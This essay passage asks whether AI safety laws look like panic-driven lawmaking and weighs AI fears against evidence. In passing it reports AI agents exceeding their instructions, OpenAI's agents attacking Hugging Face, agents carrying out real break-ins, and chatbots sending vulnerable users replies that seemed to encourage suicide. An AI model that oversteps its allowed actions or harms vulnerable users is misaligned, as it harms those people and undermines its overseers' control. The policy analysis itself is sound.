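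AI could fall under either exception, depending on its use. A chatbot that helps with homework is closer to the hammer, so waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is closer to uranium. Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, ignores this difference when he says that "we should do nothing about AI" until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Thierer is less absolute. Where regulation proves necessary, he generally prefers disclosure to restriction, which leaves room for a law requiring developers to report dangerous test results before anyone is hurt.

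## Do AI safety laws look like panic-driven lawmaking?

Opponents of AI regulation predict that frightened legislators will pass hasty laws that do more harm than good. It is easy to check whether a law was hasty, because legislatures record when they took up a bill, how they voted and what they changed. The main laws on frontier AI have little in common with two British laws that critics often cite as products of panic. Some narrower measures, such as Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT, resemble those British laws more closely.

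### The marks of panic

*Panic Policy Making* (Hunter and Brisbin, 2007) examines bans on pit bulls and other dogs in Canada and the United States. It defines panic policymaking as the rapid creation of laws in a state of "sudden, unreasoning, and excessive fear and anger". The process usually starts with a shocking injury, such as a dog killing a child. News outlets blame a single culprit, even though the cause is complicated. A small group of officials then picks a familiar remedy without comparing alternatives or planning how to enforce it. The new law reassures the public but may do little to prevent further injuries.

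Luccioni and LaCroix add that the measures adopted in a panic often outlast it. Together with the British cases, these accounts suggest seven marks of panic-driven law:

- Trigger. A shocking event comes shortly before the law.
- Speed. Legislators act within weeks or months and cut short the usual stages.
- Near-unanimity. Hardly anyone votes against the law.
- Thin evidence. Legislators hear few experts or rely on bad figures.
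- Poor aim. The law is symbolic, or it covers the wrong things.
- Severity. The penalties are harsh for the harm involved.
- Persistence. The law remains after the fear has gone.

No single sign, such as speed, is strong evidence that panic drove a law. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives the Coronavirus Act 2020 as an example of a bill that ministers rushed because the need was urgent. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills that Parliament has hurried through since 1974, most of them in one day in the Commons. One was a 1982 bill to undo the accidental effects of a repeal on Scottish land valuation, which presumably was not a response to public fear.

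Legislators' own accounts do not settle whether panic drove a law either. Hunter and Brisbin wrote to thirty Canadian mayors about dog breed bans, and officials from ten municipalities replied. Nearly all said they had responded to public demand, and none described the law as a panic, but officials in three of the municipalities knew of no attacks.

The marks also cannot show that a danger is small, because a legislature can handle a real danger badly. The word "excessive" in Hunter and Brisbin's definition has the same problem as the disproportion criterion for a moral panic.

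### Horror films and pit bulls

When home video became popular in Britain around 1980, the film censors had no legal power over it, and small distributors filled shops with low-budget horror films. Petley's *Are We Insane?* dates the first national newspaper story about the danger to 12 May 1982, when the *Daily Mail* warned that children were using their parents' machines to watch sex and violence. The *Mail* began campaigning for a ban the following February. The government then supported a bill from a backbencher, Graham Bright, a route that let it avoid consulting the video industry.

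In November 1983 Bright showed MPs a compilation of the worst scenes. Later that month, a report claimed that four in ten children over six had seen a "video nasty", a figure Petley calls "entirely phony". The National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future* gives the claim as 37 per cent of children under seven, and says few in the press or the Commons dissented. Newspapers also blamed horror films for a rape by a brain-damaged man who had taken drink and drugs beforehand and was on bail for two earlier assaults.

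The Dangerous Dogs Act had a more obvious trigger. On 8 May 1991 two pit bull terriers mauled a man named Frank Tempest. Ten days later another dog of the same type badly injured six-year-old Rucksana Khan in Bradford. By 22 May the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, had stopped imports and promised to outlaw ownership, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. The Labour opposition promised to help but complained that his plans were too vague. On 10 June the government imposed a timetable to finish every Commons stage by 4 a.m. the next day. Hansard records that the Conservative MP Nicholas Budgen suspected ministers of giving in to popular newspapers, which the Leader of the House denied.

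| Mark | Video Recordings Act 1984 | Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Newspaper stories rather than one event | Three attacks in May 1991 |
| Speed | 26 months from the first national story to enactment | 78 days from the first attack to enactment |
| Near-unanimity | No opposition at second or third reading | Support from the main opposition party |
| Thin evidence | Yes: a doubtful survey and a film compilation | Partly: a few days of talks with experts on the ban |
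| Poor aim | Covered nearly all feature films on video | Disputed |
| Severity | Criminal convictions and heavy fines | Compulsory destruction of dogs |
| Persistence | Parliament revived it in 2010 | Still in force, with changes |

The video law fits the pattern well. It criminalised supplying almost any feature film without a certificate, although police and courts had already removed most of the nasties from the market under an older law. Petley counts 1,703 convictions between 1995 and 2007. But a panic can produce a law slowly. The process took more than two years, and according to the official text of UK Parliament's *Video Recordings Act 1984* (1984), the Act was not wholly in force until September 1988.

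The law's survival is harder to interpret. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Act's provisions were unenforceable because Britain had failed to notify the European Commission of it. Parliament could have let them lapse when the mistake came to light, but it brought them back into force in January 2010. This may show how panic leaves lasting controls, or only that parents had come to find age ratings useful.

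LCCSA's *Muzzling the menace* (2012), an article on the website of an association of London criminal solicitors, calls the usual description of the dog law as knee-jerk a caricature. The government had consulted on dog control in 1990, and Labour had proposed similar measures that March. There were also practical reasons for some of the hurry in 1991. Owners needed time to apply for exemptions before the ban on possession began in November, and ministers said that an import ban without a domestic one would breach Britain's international obligations.

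Whether the law was badly aimed depends on what share of London's dogs were pit bulls, a figure no one gave in the debate. Pit bulls accounted for 111 of 465 serious dog attacks in London in the previous year, so one MP complained that the ban dealt with only a quarter of the problem. But if pit bulls made up, say, 1 per cent of London's dogs (an invented figure), a pit bull would have been about 31 times as likely as another dog to make a serious attack, and a law aimed at pit bulls would make some sense.

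The compulsory destruction of dogs is harder to defend. A member of the House of Lords complained in 1995 that Britain had mandatory death sentences only for "treason, murder and dangerous dogs" (Hansard, 1995). Parliament gave the courts more discretion two years later.

### How do the AI laws compare?

The AI measures below differ in what set them off and in how much they changed before a final decision.

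| Measure | Dates | Votes | Changes on the way | Main duties | Marks of panic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024, vetoed September 2024 | Senate 32–1 at first; Assembly about three to one | Legislators dropped a new regulator and perjury penalties | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, outside audits | Near-unanimity in the first Senate vote |
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025 | Large majorities | Legislators added publication duties after an expert report | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Arguably symbolic |
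| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Near-unanimity in the Senate |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI models | AI Act proposed April 2021, in force August 2024; these rules applied from August 2025 | European Parliament 523–46, with 49 abstentions | Negotiators created separate duties for the most powerful models | Document models; test the most powerful and report incidents | No early impact assessment; large fines |
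| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Issued March 2023, lifted April 2023 | None: a regulator decided | OpenAI added privacy information and age checks | Stop processing data about people in Italy | Trigger, speed, severity |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Introduced January 2025, signed October 2025 | Very few against | Legislators dropped limits on features that encourage heavy use | Say that the chatbot is not human; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Trigger, near-unanimity |

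SB 1047 was a response to forecasts rather than to a shocking injury, so timing it from an event requires choosing one. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious candidate. SB 53 became law 34 months after that, and the RAISE Act almost 37. Both took far longer than the Dangerous Dogs Act but not much longer than the Video Recordings Act.

The AI laws differ more clearly in their use of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics and policy specialists to study the regulation of frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and legislators then amended SB 53 to include the kind of transparency duties the group had favoured. In the British cases, Parliament relied on a questionable survey about horror films when it legislated, and after announcing the pit bull ban, ministers were still discussing with experts whether neutering could make the dogs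 safe.

Of the AI bills, SB 1047 looks most like a product of fear. Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it and that its language was "distinctly alarmist". But that language does not make the bill's duties irrational. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it required their developers to plan for disasters and arrange audits. Unlike the law on pit bulls, it was not a ban.

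Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of any rule based on training costs. But those costs were a practical basis for the law because a developer knows them before training a model, whereas nobody can measure how dangerous the model is until afterwards.

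SB 53 has almost the opposite weakness, and a critic could call it symbolic. Several leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so part of the law only makes existing practice compulsory. The companies with the heaviest duties all have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of their revenue. The law is not purely symbolic, though, because it gives the state information about serious incidents that companies might prefer to keep private.

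Two other California bills from the same legislative session dealt with who should check AI companies. In its original form, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills try to build expertise, which legislators in a hurry tend to neglect.

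### Europe's late amendments

In 2023 Grady and Castro argued that the European Union was making policy in a panic. The European Commission had designed the AI Act to regulate AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the European Parliament drafted amendments that would have counted text generators as high-risk regardless of their use. The members had to put text generators in a category called "other" because they fit none of the listed uses. Grady and Castro called this ad hoc, and pointed out that the Commission's assessment of the Act's likely effects had not covered generative AI.

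They were right that legislators were proposing duties whose costs nobody had officially estimated, which is one sign of panic. The proposed category was also crude, since it grouped a program that drafts birthday messages with one that advises on medicines because both generate text.

But the EU had begun to consider general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. National governments discussed it in 2021, and the position they adopted on 6 December 2022 included rules for it. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it cannot have prompted those rules. The EU also had a good reason to depart from the original design. A model that can write a contract, a computer program or a school essay can't be classified by a single use. If the law regulated only the businesses that applied the model, they would be responsible for risks that only its developer could investigate.

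The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and adds testing, security and incident reporting for the most powerful. Penalties can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than in California. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, and negotiators took another few weeks to agree. The early amendments may have been a reaction to alarm, but months of bargaining removed their worst feature, which was treating all text generators as high-risk.

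In 2026 the EU delayed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk uses. These were due to start in August 2026 for areas such as employment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The same law added bans, effective December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Legislators were relaxing the timetable for general duties while moving quickly against a visible abuse.

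### Measures that look more like panic

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault had exposed some users' personal details. It used emergency powers, and no legislature voted on the action. OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy. Grady and Castro call the authority's ban unprecedented and note that the Italian government considered it unnecessary.

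The order was fast and drastic, but it lacked several other marks of panic-driven lawmaking. The authority enforced an existing privacy law and named specific faults, including the lack of age checks and of information about how OpenAI used personal data. It lifted the order after four weeks, when OpenAI had made changes. Critics may be right that it could have asked for the same changes without stopping the service. The order was more like an overreaction by one regulator than a national panic.

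Companion chatbots are a closer match for the dog attacks. California passed SB 243 almost unanimously after parents had sued over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and any legislator who voted no risked appearing indifferent to dead children. Yet the law's main duties address the reported harm directly. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might end up barring minors from chatbots altogether.

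Temporary halts to data centre construction are the most drastic response to a local grievance. Besides New York state and Thailand, Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco and the Canadian city of Hamilton among the places that have imposed them. Hunter and Brisbin would expect panic policy in small councils, where a few members can pass a rule with little outside scrutiny. A halt blocks well-designed data centres as well as bad ones.

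However, a temporary halt can give officials time to collect the evidence they would ignore in a panic. A council behaves sensibly if it uses the time to measure noise and water use and then sets conditions for new sites, but one that keeps renewing the halt without studying anything is closer to Hunter and Brisbin's description. In one of their Canadian cases, Edmonton considered turning its restrictions on pit bulls into a ban and adding other breeds in 2003, but kept its existing rules after hearing from vets and owners who opposed the change.

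### Calm legislators or effective lobbyists?

A sceptic can reply that AI laws are mild because AI companies are powerful. Pit bull owners could not match the lobbying of OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which opposed SB 1047. The early video business was weak too. According to Petley, it consisted of small independent distributors because the major film companies had at first stayed away. If panic produces harsh laws only when the target is weak, a mild AI law does not show that legislators were calm.

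*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?* compares dangerous-dog policies in western Europe and finds that even a single dog bite can force politicians to act, but that institutions affect what they do. The same public alarm can lead to a much weaker law where there is a veto, a second chamber or a well-funded industry.

The first drafts are therefore better evidence than the final texts of what legislators wanted. Early versions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were stricter and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But even these drafts applied to only a handful of large developers and did not regulate ordinary uses. Lobbying cannot easily explain those limits, unless the drafters included them because they expected opposition. The British bills, by contrast, were broad from the start, or nearly so.

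The changes to those drafts can also help show whether lawmakers were persuaded or pressured. An objection that exposes an unworkable duty improves a law, and the removal of perjury penalties from SB 1047 may be an example, since engineers can be honestly wrong about a model. The tenfold cut in New York's maximum first fine is more suspicious. Officials there had learned nothing that justified treating a violation as a tenth as serious, although matching California's law was a legitimate aim. Edmonton's officials also had mixed motives. They cited evidence from other cities, but they also feared angering 8,000 owners of the breeds they had considered adding.

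Industry support is no clearer a sign of whether a law is driven by panic. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but companies may support a law because it is reasonable, because it costs them little or because they fear a harsher one. Such support can also occur during a panic. In 1983, during the British panic over videos, a representative of video retailers, who were facing police raids, said that legislation might not be a bad thing for them.

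The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the strongest recent example of restraint. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 1991, Parliament took the same length of time to go from the first pit bull attack to a criminal law. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

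A voluntary scheme can still lead to a hasty law. In April 1983 Britain's film censors and video distributors announced a voluntary classification system. Eleven weeks later, before anyone could have known whether it worked, Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that voluntary regulation was not enough. A binding law would be a reasonable next step if the accord fails after a fair trial. But if another incident leads Congress to replace it within days, without hearings on what went wrong, the comparison with 1991 will be much closer.

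A slow or diluted law is good evidence against the claim that panic is already producing harsh AI legislation. It is weak evidence about whether the public is panicking, because legislators can delay even when people are frightened. It is no evidence about how dangerous AI is, because lobbying can weaken a law whether or not it is needed. Panic is an unlikely explanation for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, given the hearings, the expert report and the limited scope of even the early drafts, though lobbying probably accounts for some of their mildness.

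## Which AI fears fit which framing?

A state that regulates companion chatbots and a town that halts a data centre are acting on different fears. One fear may be exaggerated and the other sound, so a single verdict on "fear of AI" might not fit both. For several of the fears, researchers have now measured effects that people could only predict when they first raised concerns.

### Election misinformation

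In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86 per cent of AI researchers also expressed serious concern about AI and the spread of false information.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute) examined every case from the 2024 elections in a database kept by *Wired*. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his own voice. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the other 39 fakes would have cost at most a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. In the United States, one tracking project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed or badly cropped videos, as AI-generated ones.

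The best-known case was a recorded call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. It also reports that AI did not drive the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, which were about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they had a reason to read the cases this way. Their database would also miss fakes that nobody noticed. The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars matters to someone who wants thousands of clips, though Kapoor and Narayanan answer that reaching an audience is harder than making the material. Precautions may also have helped, since technology companies had made commitments on election safety and regulators fined the consultant behind the Biden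 call $6 million. Still, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also notes that deceptive use in 2024 was limited compared with what researchers had expected, with some exceptions.

The predictions for the 2024 elections are the best example of a technopanic among the AI fears. People had very similar worries before the 2020 US election, and the predicted disaster did not happen either time. AI could still harm elections more slowly. According to the research reviewed in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change support for a candidate. Campaigns are also using AI more, often without saying so, and most state laws on election deepfakes only require disclosure (The American Prospect, 2026).

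### Cheating and lost skills

Cheating was common long before ChatGPT. In surveys of American high schools by Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University, 60 to 70 per cent of students admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month, and the share did not rise in 2023. Since then, the share of British undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work has risen from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025, according to surveys for the Higher Education Policy Institute. Much of this use was legitimate, such as asking for an explanation, but 18 per cent of undergraduates had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

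The fear that students will learn less has better support. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. A chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. The experiment shows how learning can suffer, but it covered one school and a short period, so it can't be used to estimate how much skill a generation will lose.

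The reaction to people suspected of cheating with AI resembles a classic moral panic more closely than anything else in the AI debate. Luccioni and LaCroix describe universities that promote AI in their courses and then punish students for using it. Detection software is biased against people who are not native English speakers, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was inaccurate. Outside universities, amateur detectives search books for signs of AI, and authors have lost contracts over suspicions that they used it. Black and other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately.

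Students accused of cheating with AI are easy to identify and have little power, as Cohen's theory requires. A suspicious turn of phrase now marks them out, as a fur-collared anorak marked out Mods in 1964. But many students do hand in AI-generated work. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted such work to real exams, markers missed 94 per cent of it. Universities can therefore miss most of the cheating and still punish students who did nothing wrong.

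### A suicide in Belgium

In March 2023, the newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a Belgian man in his thirties who had spent about six weeks talking to a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. He was already deeply anxious about climate change. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot, and some of its messages to him seemed to encourage suicide.

Grady and Castro objected that coverage of the case "dangerously" implied that AI had caused the death, and that the coverage repeated claims from the nineteenth-century panic over novels. They cite an old newspaper story that blamed "sentimental novels" for the suicide of Cecile Guimaraes, a 16-year-old whose father had forbidden her to receive attention from young men.

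They were right that one report could not establish the cause, since the man was already in distress and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to what each person types, including messages about suicide. The app also keeps a record, so investigators can read the exact replies he received. Calling the report a repeat of the scare about novels assumed that those replies made no difference, which nobody had established either.

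Parents then sued AI companies over the deaths of their children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI replied that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

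The allegations in a complaint are unproven, and both the complaint and the company's answer are partisan. A trial in Garcia's case would have tested some of the evidence, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had business ties to it, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement does not establish that the chatbot caused any of the deaths.

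On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Because a company has little reason to invent such a fault, the admission is good evidence that the product had a dangerous defect, though not that the defect caused a particular death.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people confide in a chatbot, but not whether it helps or harms them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one shortly before.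 People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide will also never appear in lawsuits.

Research has not settled the question of cause. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 adults, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had assigned people to types of conversation, not to amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial included no children, and nobody could ethically assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot with weak safeguards. However, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and researchers could learn something by comparing its former users just below that age with users just above it.

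Evidence now shows that chatbots have given dangerous replies to vulnerable people, including children, and that companies' safeguards have failed. We don't know how many deaths chatbots have caused, or whether they raise the suicide rate at all, so claims of an epidemic of chatbot suicides go beyond the evidence. But the comparison with novels is less convincing than it once was.

### Jobs

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this against the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among new graduates rises every summer, so they compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older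 graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result.

Payroll records give more reason for worry. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. That left employment in the more exposed group 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (1 − 89/110), compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

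Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the gap between occupations began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they take education into account, and it is smaller in national surveys. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bertheau (2026) reports in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3 per cent since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But Statistics Canada found that the monthly hiring rate for young workers had fallen less in jobs that AI might replace, from 3.2 to 3 per cent, than in jobs with little exposure to AI, from 4 to 3.3 per cent, according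 to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in the United States.

The American results are compatible, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. She would not count as unemployed, but the move would still damage her career.

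Employers attributed 120,136 planned US job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That is about 13,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. In an OECD survey cited by People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting staff.

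Claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment are therefore false, but most people fear future job losses. A large majority of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, while only 16 per cent of workers in the OECD survey were very worried about losing their own job to AI within a year. Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear covered up to five years, so it has not yet been proved wrong. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, who expects the next recession to be the real test, told Fortune that serious disruption would show up in the mix of jobs people hold and in long unemployment among exposed workers.

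None of the framings explains the fear about AI's effect on jobs well. This fear has no agreed villain, and it has grown among young people who use AI. Some company leaders may exaggerate what AI can do to workers, but researchers who have nothing to sell can check those claims against payroll data.

### Electricity and water

Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the US grid, if they took over all of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, or about 350 watt-hours per search. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. An agent may do many times the work of a single answer, and Google's figure excludes training the model, but the estimate is more than 1,400 times that figure, which makes it an extreme case.

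Total electricity use is a firmer basis for concern. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Households can pay for this growth even if they never use AI. In one auction for future power supply in PJM, the electricity market that covers much of the eastern United States, the independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres.

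Fears about water are easier to exaggerate. The same laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, less than the country's public water systems withdraw in half a day. The power plants that supplied their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. These national totals can still hide a serious shortage in a dry county with several large sites. Air pollution is also local. People living near Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, protested and took legal action over its gas turbines.

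Some claims about how much water each chatbot message uses can fairly be called a technopanic. The term does not explain opposition to higher bills or dirty air, because residents can measure these problems and getting used to the technology will not fix them. This opposition is usually an ordinary dispute over who bears the burden.

### Misuse, loss of control and China

The fear that AI will help someone cause mass death is partly testable, and the results so far are mixed. Tests have not shown that AI significantly helps novices in biology, but AI agents have carried out real break-ins. Warnings that present such a catastrophe as imminent or certain may be threat inflation, but requests for tests and safeguards are not.

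Fear of losing control of AI does not fit the technopanic framing well, because many people who build AI share it. It is a moral panic only in the inverted sense that Luccioni and LaCroix propose. Threat inflation fits claims that extinction is certain, but not the fear as a whole.

The fear of losing an AI race with China fits threat inflation best, though the exaggeration is about China's intentions and the consequences of coming second, not China's ability to compete.

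### Dangers that drew too little alarm

In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without the subject's consent, while commentators worried about deepfakes of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exempt such pornography, and sexual images of children, from their scepticism. They also mention the "liar's dividend", the chance for a powerful person to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

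Conversations with chatbots may be a bigger danger to elections than deepfakes, which were the focus of most predictions for 2024. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, talking to a chatbot shifted some voters' support for a candidate by several points on a 100-point scale. The participants had agreed to take part, so a real campaign might persuade far fewer people.

Researchers who start with a public alarm and ask whether it is excessive will seldom find dangers like these. Another example is the failure of safeguards in long conversations, which caused too little public alarm in 2023 to be called a panic, apart from reports like the one from Belgium.

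The table rates how well each framing explains a fear, which is a separate matter from how serious the danger is.

| Fear | Evidence so far | Moral panic | Technopanic | Threat inflation | What would change the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election misinformation | Little measurable effect in 2024; possible loss of trust | Weak | Strong for the 2024 predictions | Partial | An election in which AI demonstrably changed many votes |
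| Student cheating | Heavy AI use; no early rise in admitted cheating | Partial: students and authors face false accusations | Partial | Weak | Reliable detection, or surveys showing a clear rise |
| Lost skills | Short-term losses in an experiment; design matters | Weak | Weak | Weak | Studies that follow learners for years |
| Chatbot harm to minors | Dangerous replies and failed safeguards; effect on suicide rates unknown | Partial | Weak | Weak | Comparisons of similar children with and without access |
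| Job loss | No general displacement; weaker hiring of the young in exposed US jobs | Weak | Partial | Partial | Long unemployment among exposed workers, or a recovery in entry-level hiring |
| Data centres | Rising power demand and costs; water problems mostly local | Weak | Partial for water, weak for power | Weak | Proof that operators, not residents, bear the costs |
| Catastrophic misuse | Real cyber intrusions; no significant help to novices in biology | Weak | Weak | Partial | Trials with newer models and skilled users |
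| Loss of control | Agents exceeded their instructions; no catastrophe | Weak, unless inverted | Weak | Partial: strong only for claims of certainty | Years of reliable behaviour in independent tests, or an agent that resists shutdown outside a test |
| Losing a race with China | Close competition; little public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI | Partial | Weak | Strong | Published evidence of a Chinese crash programme |
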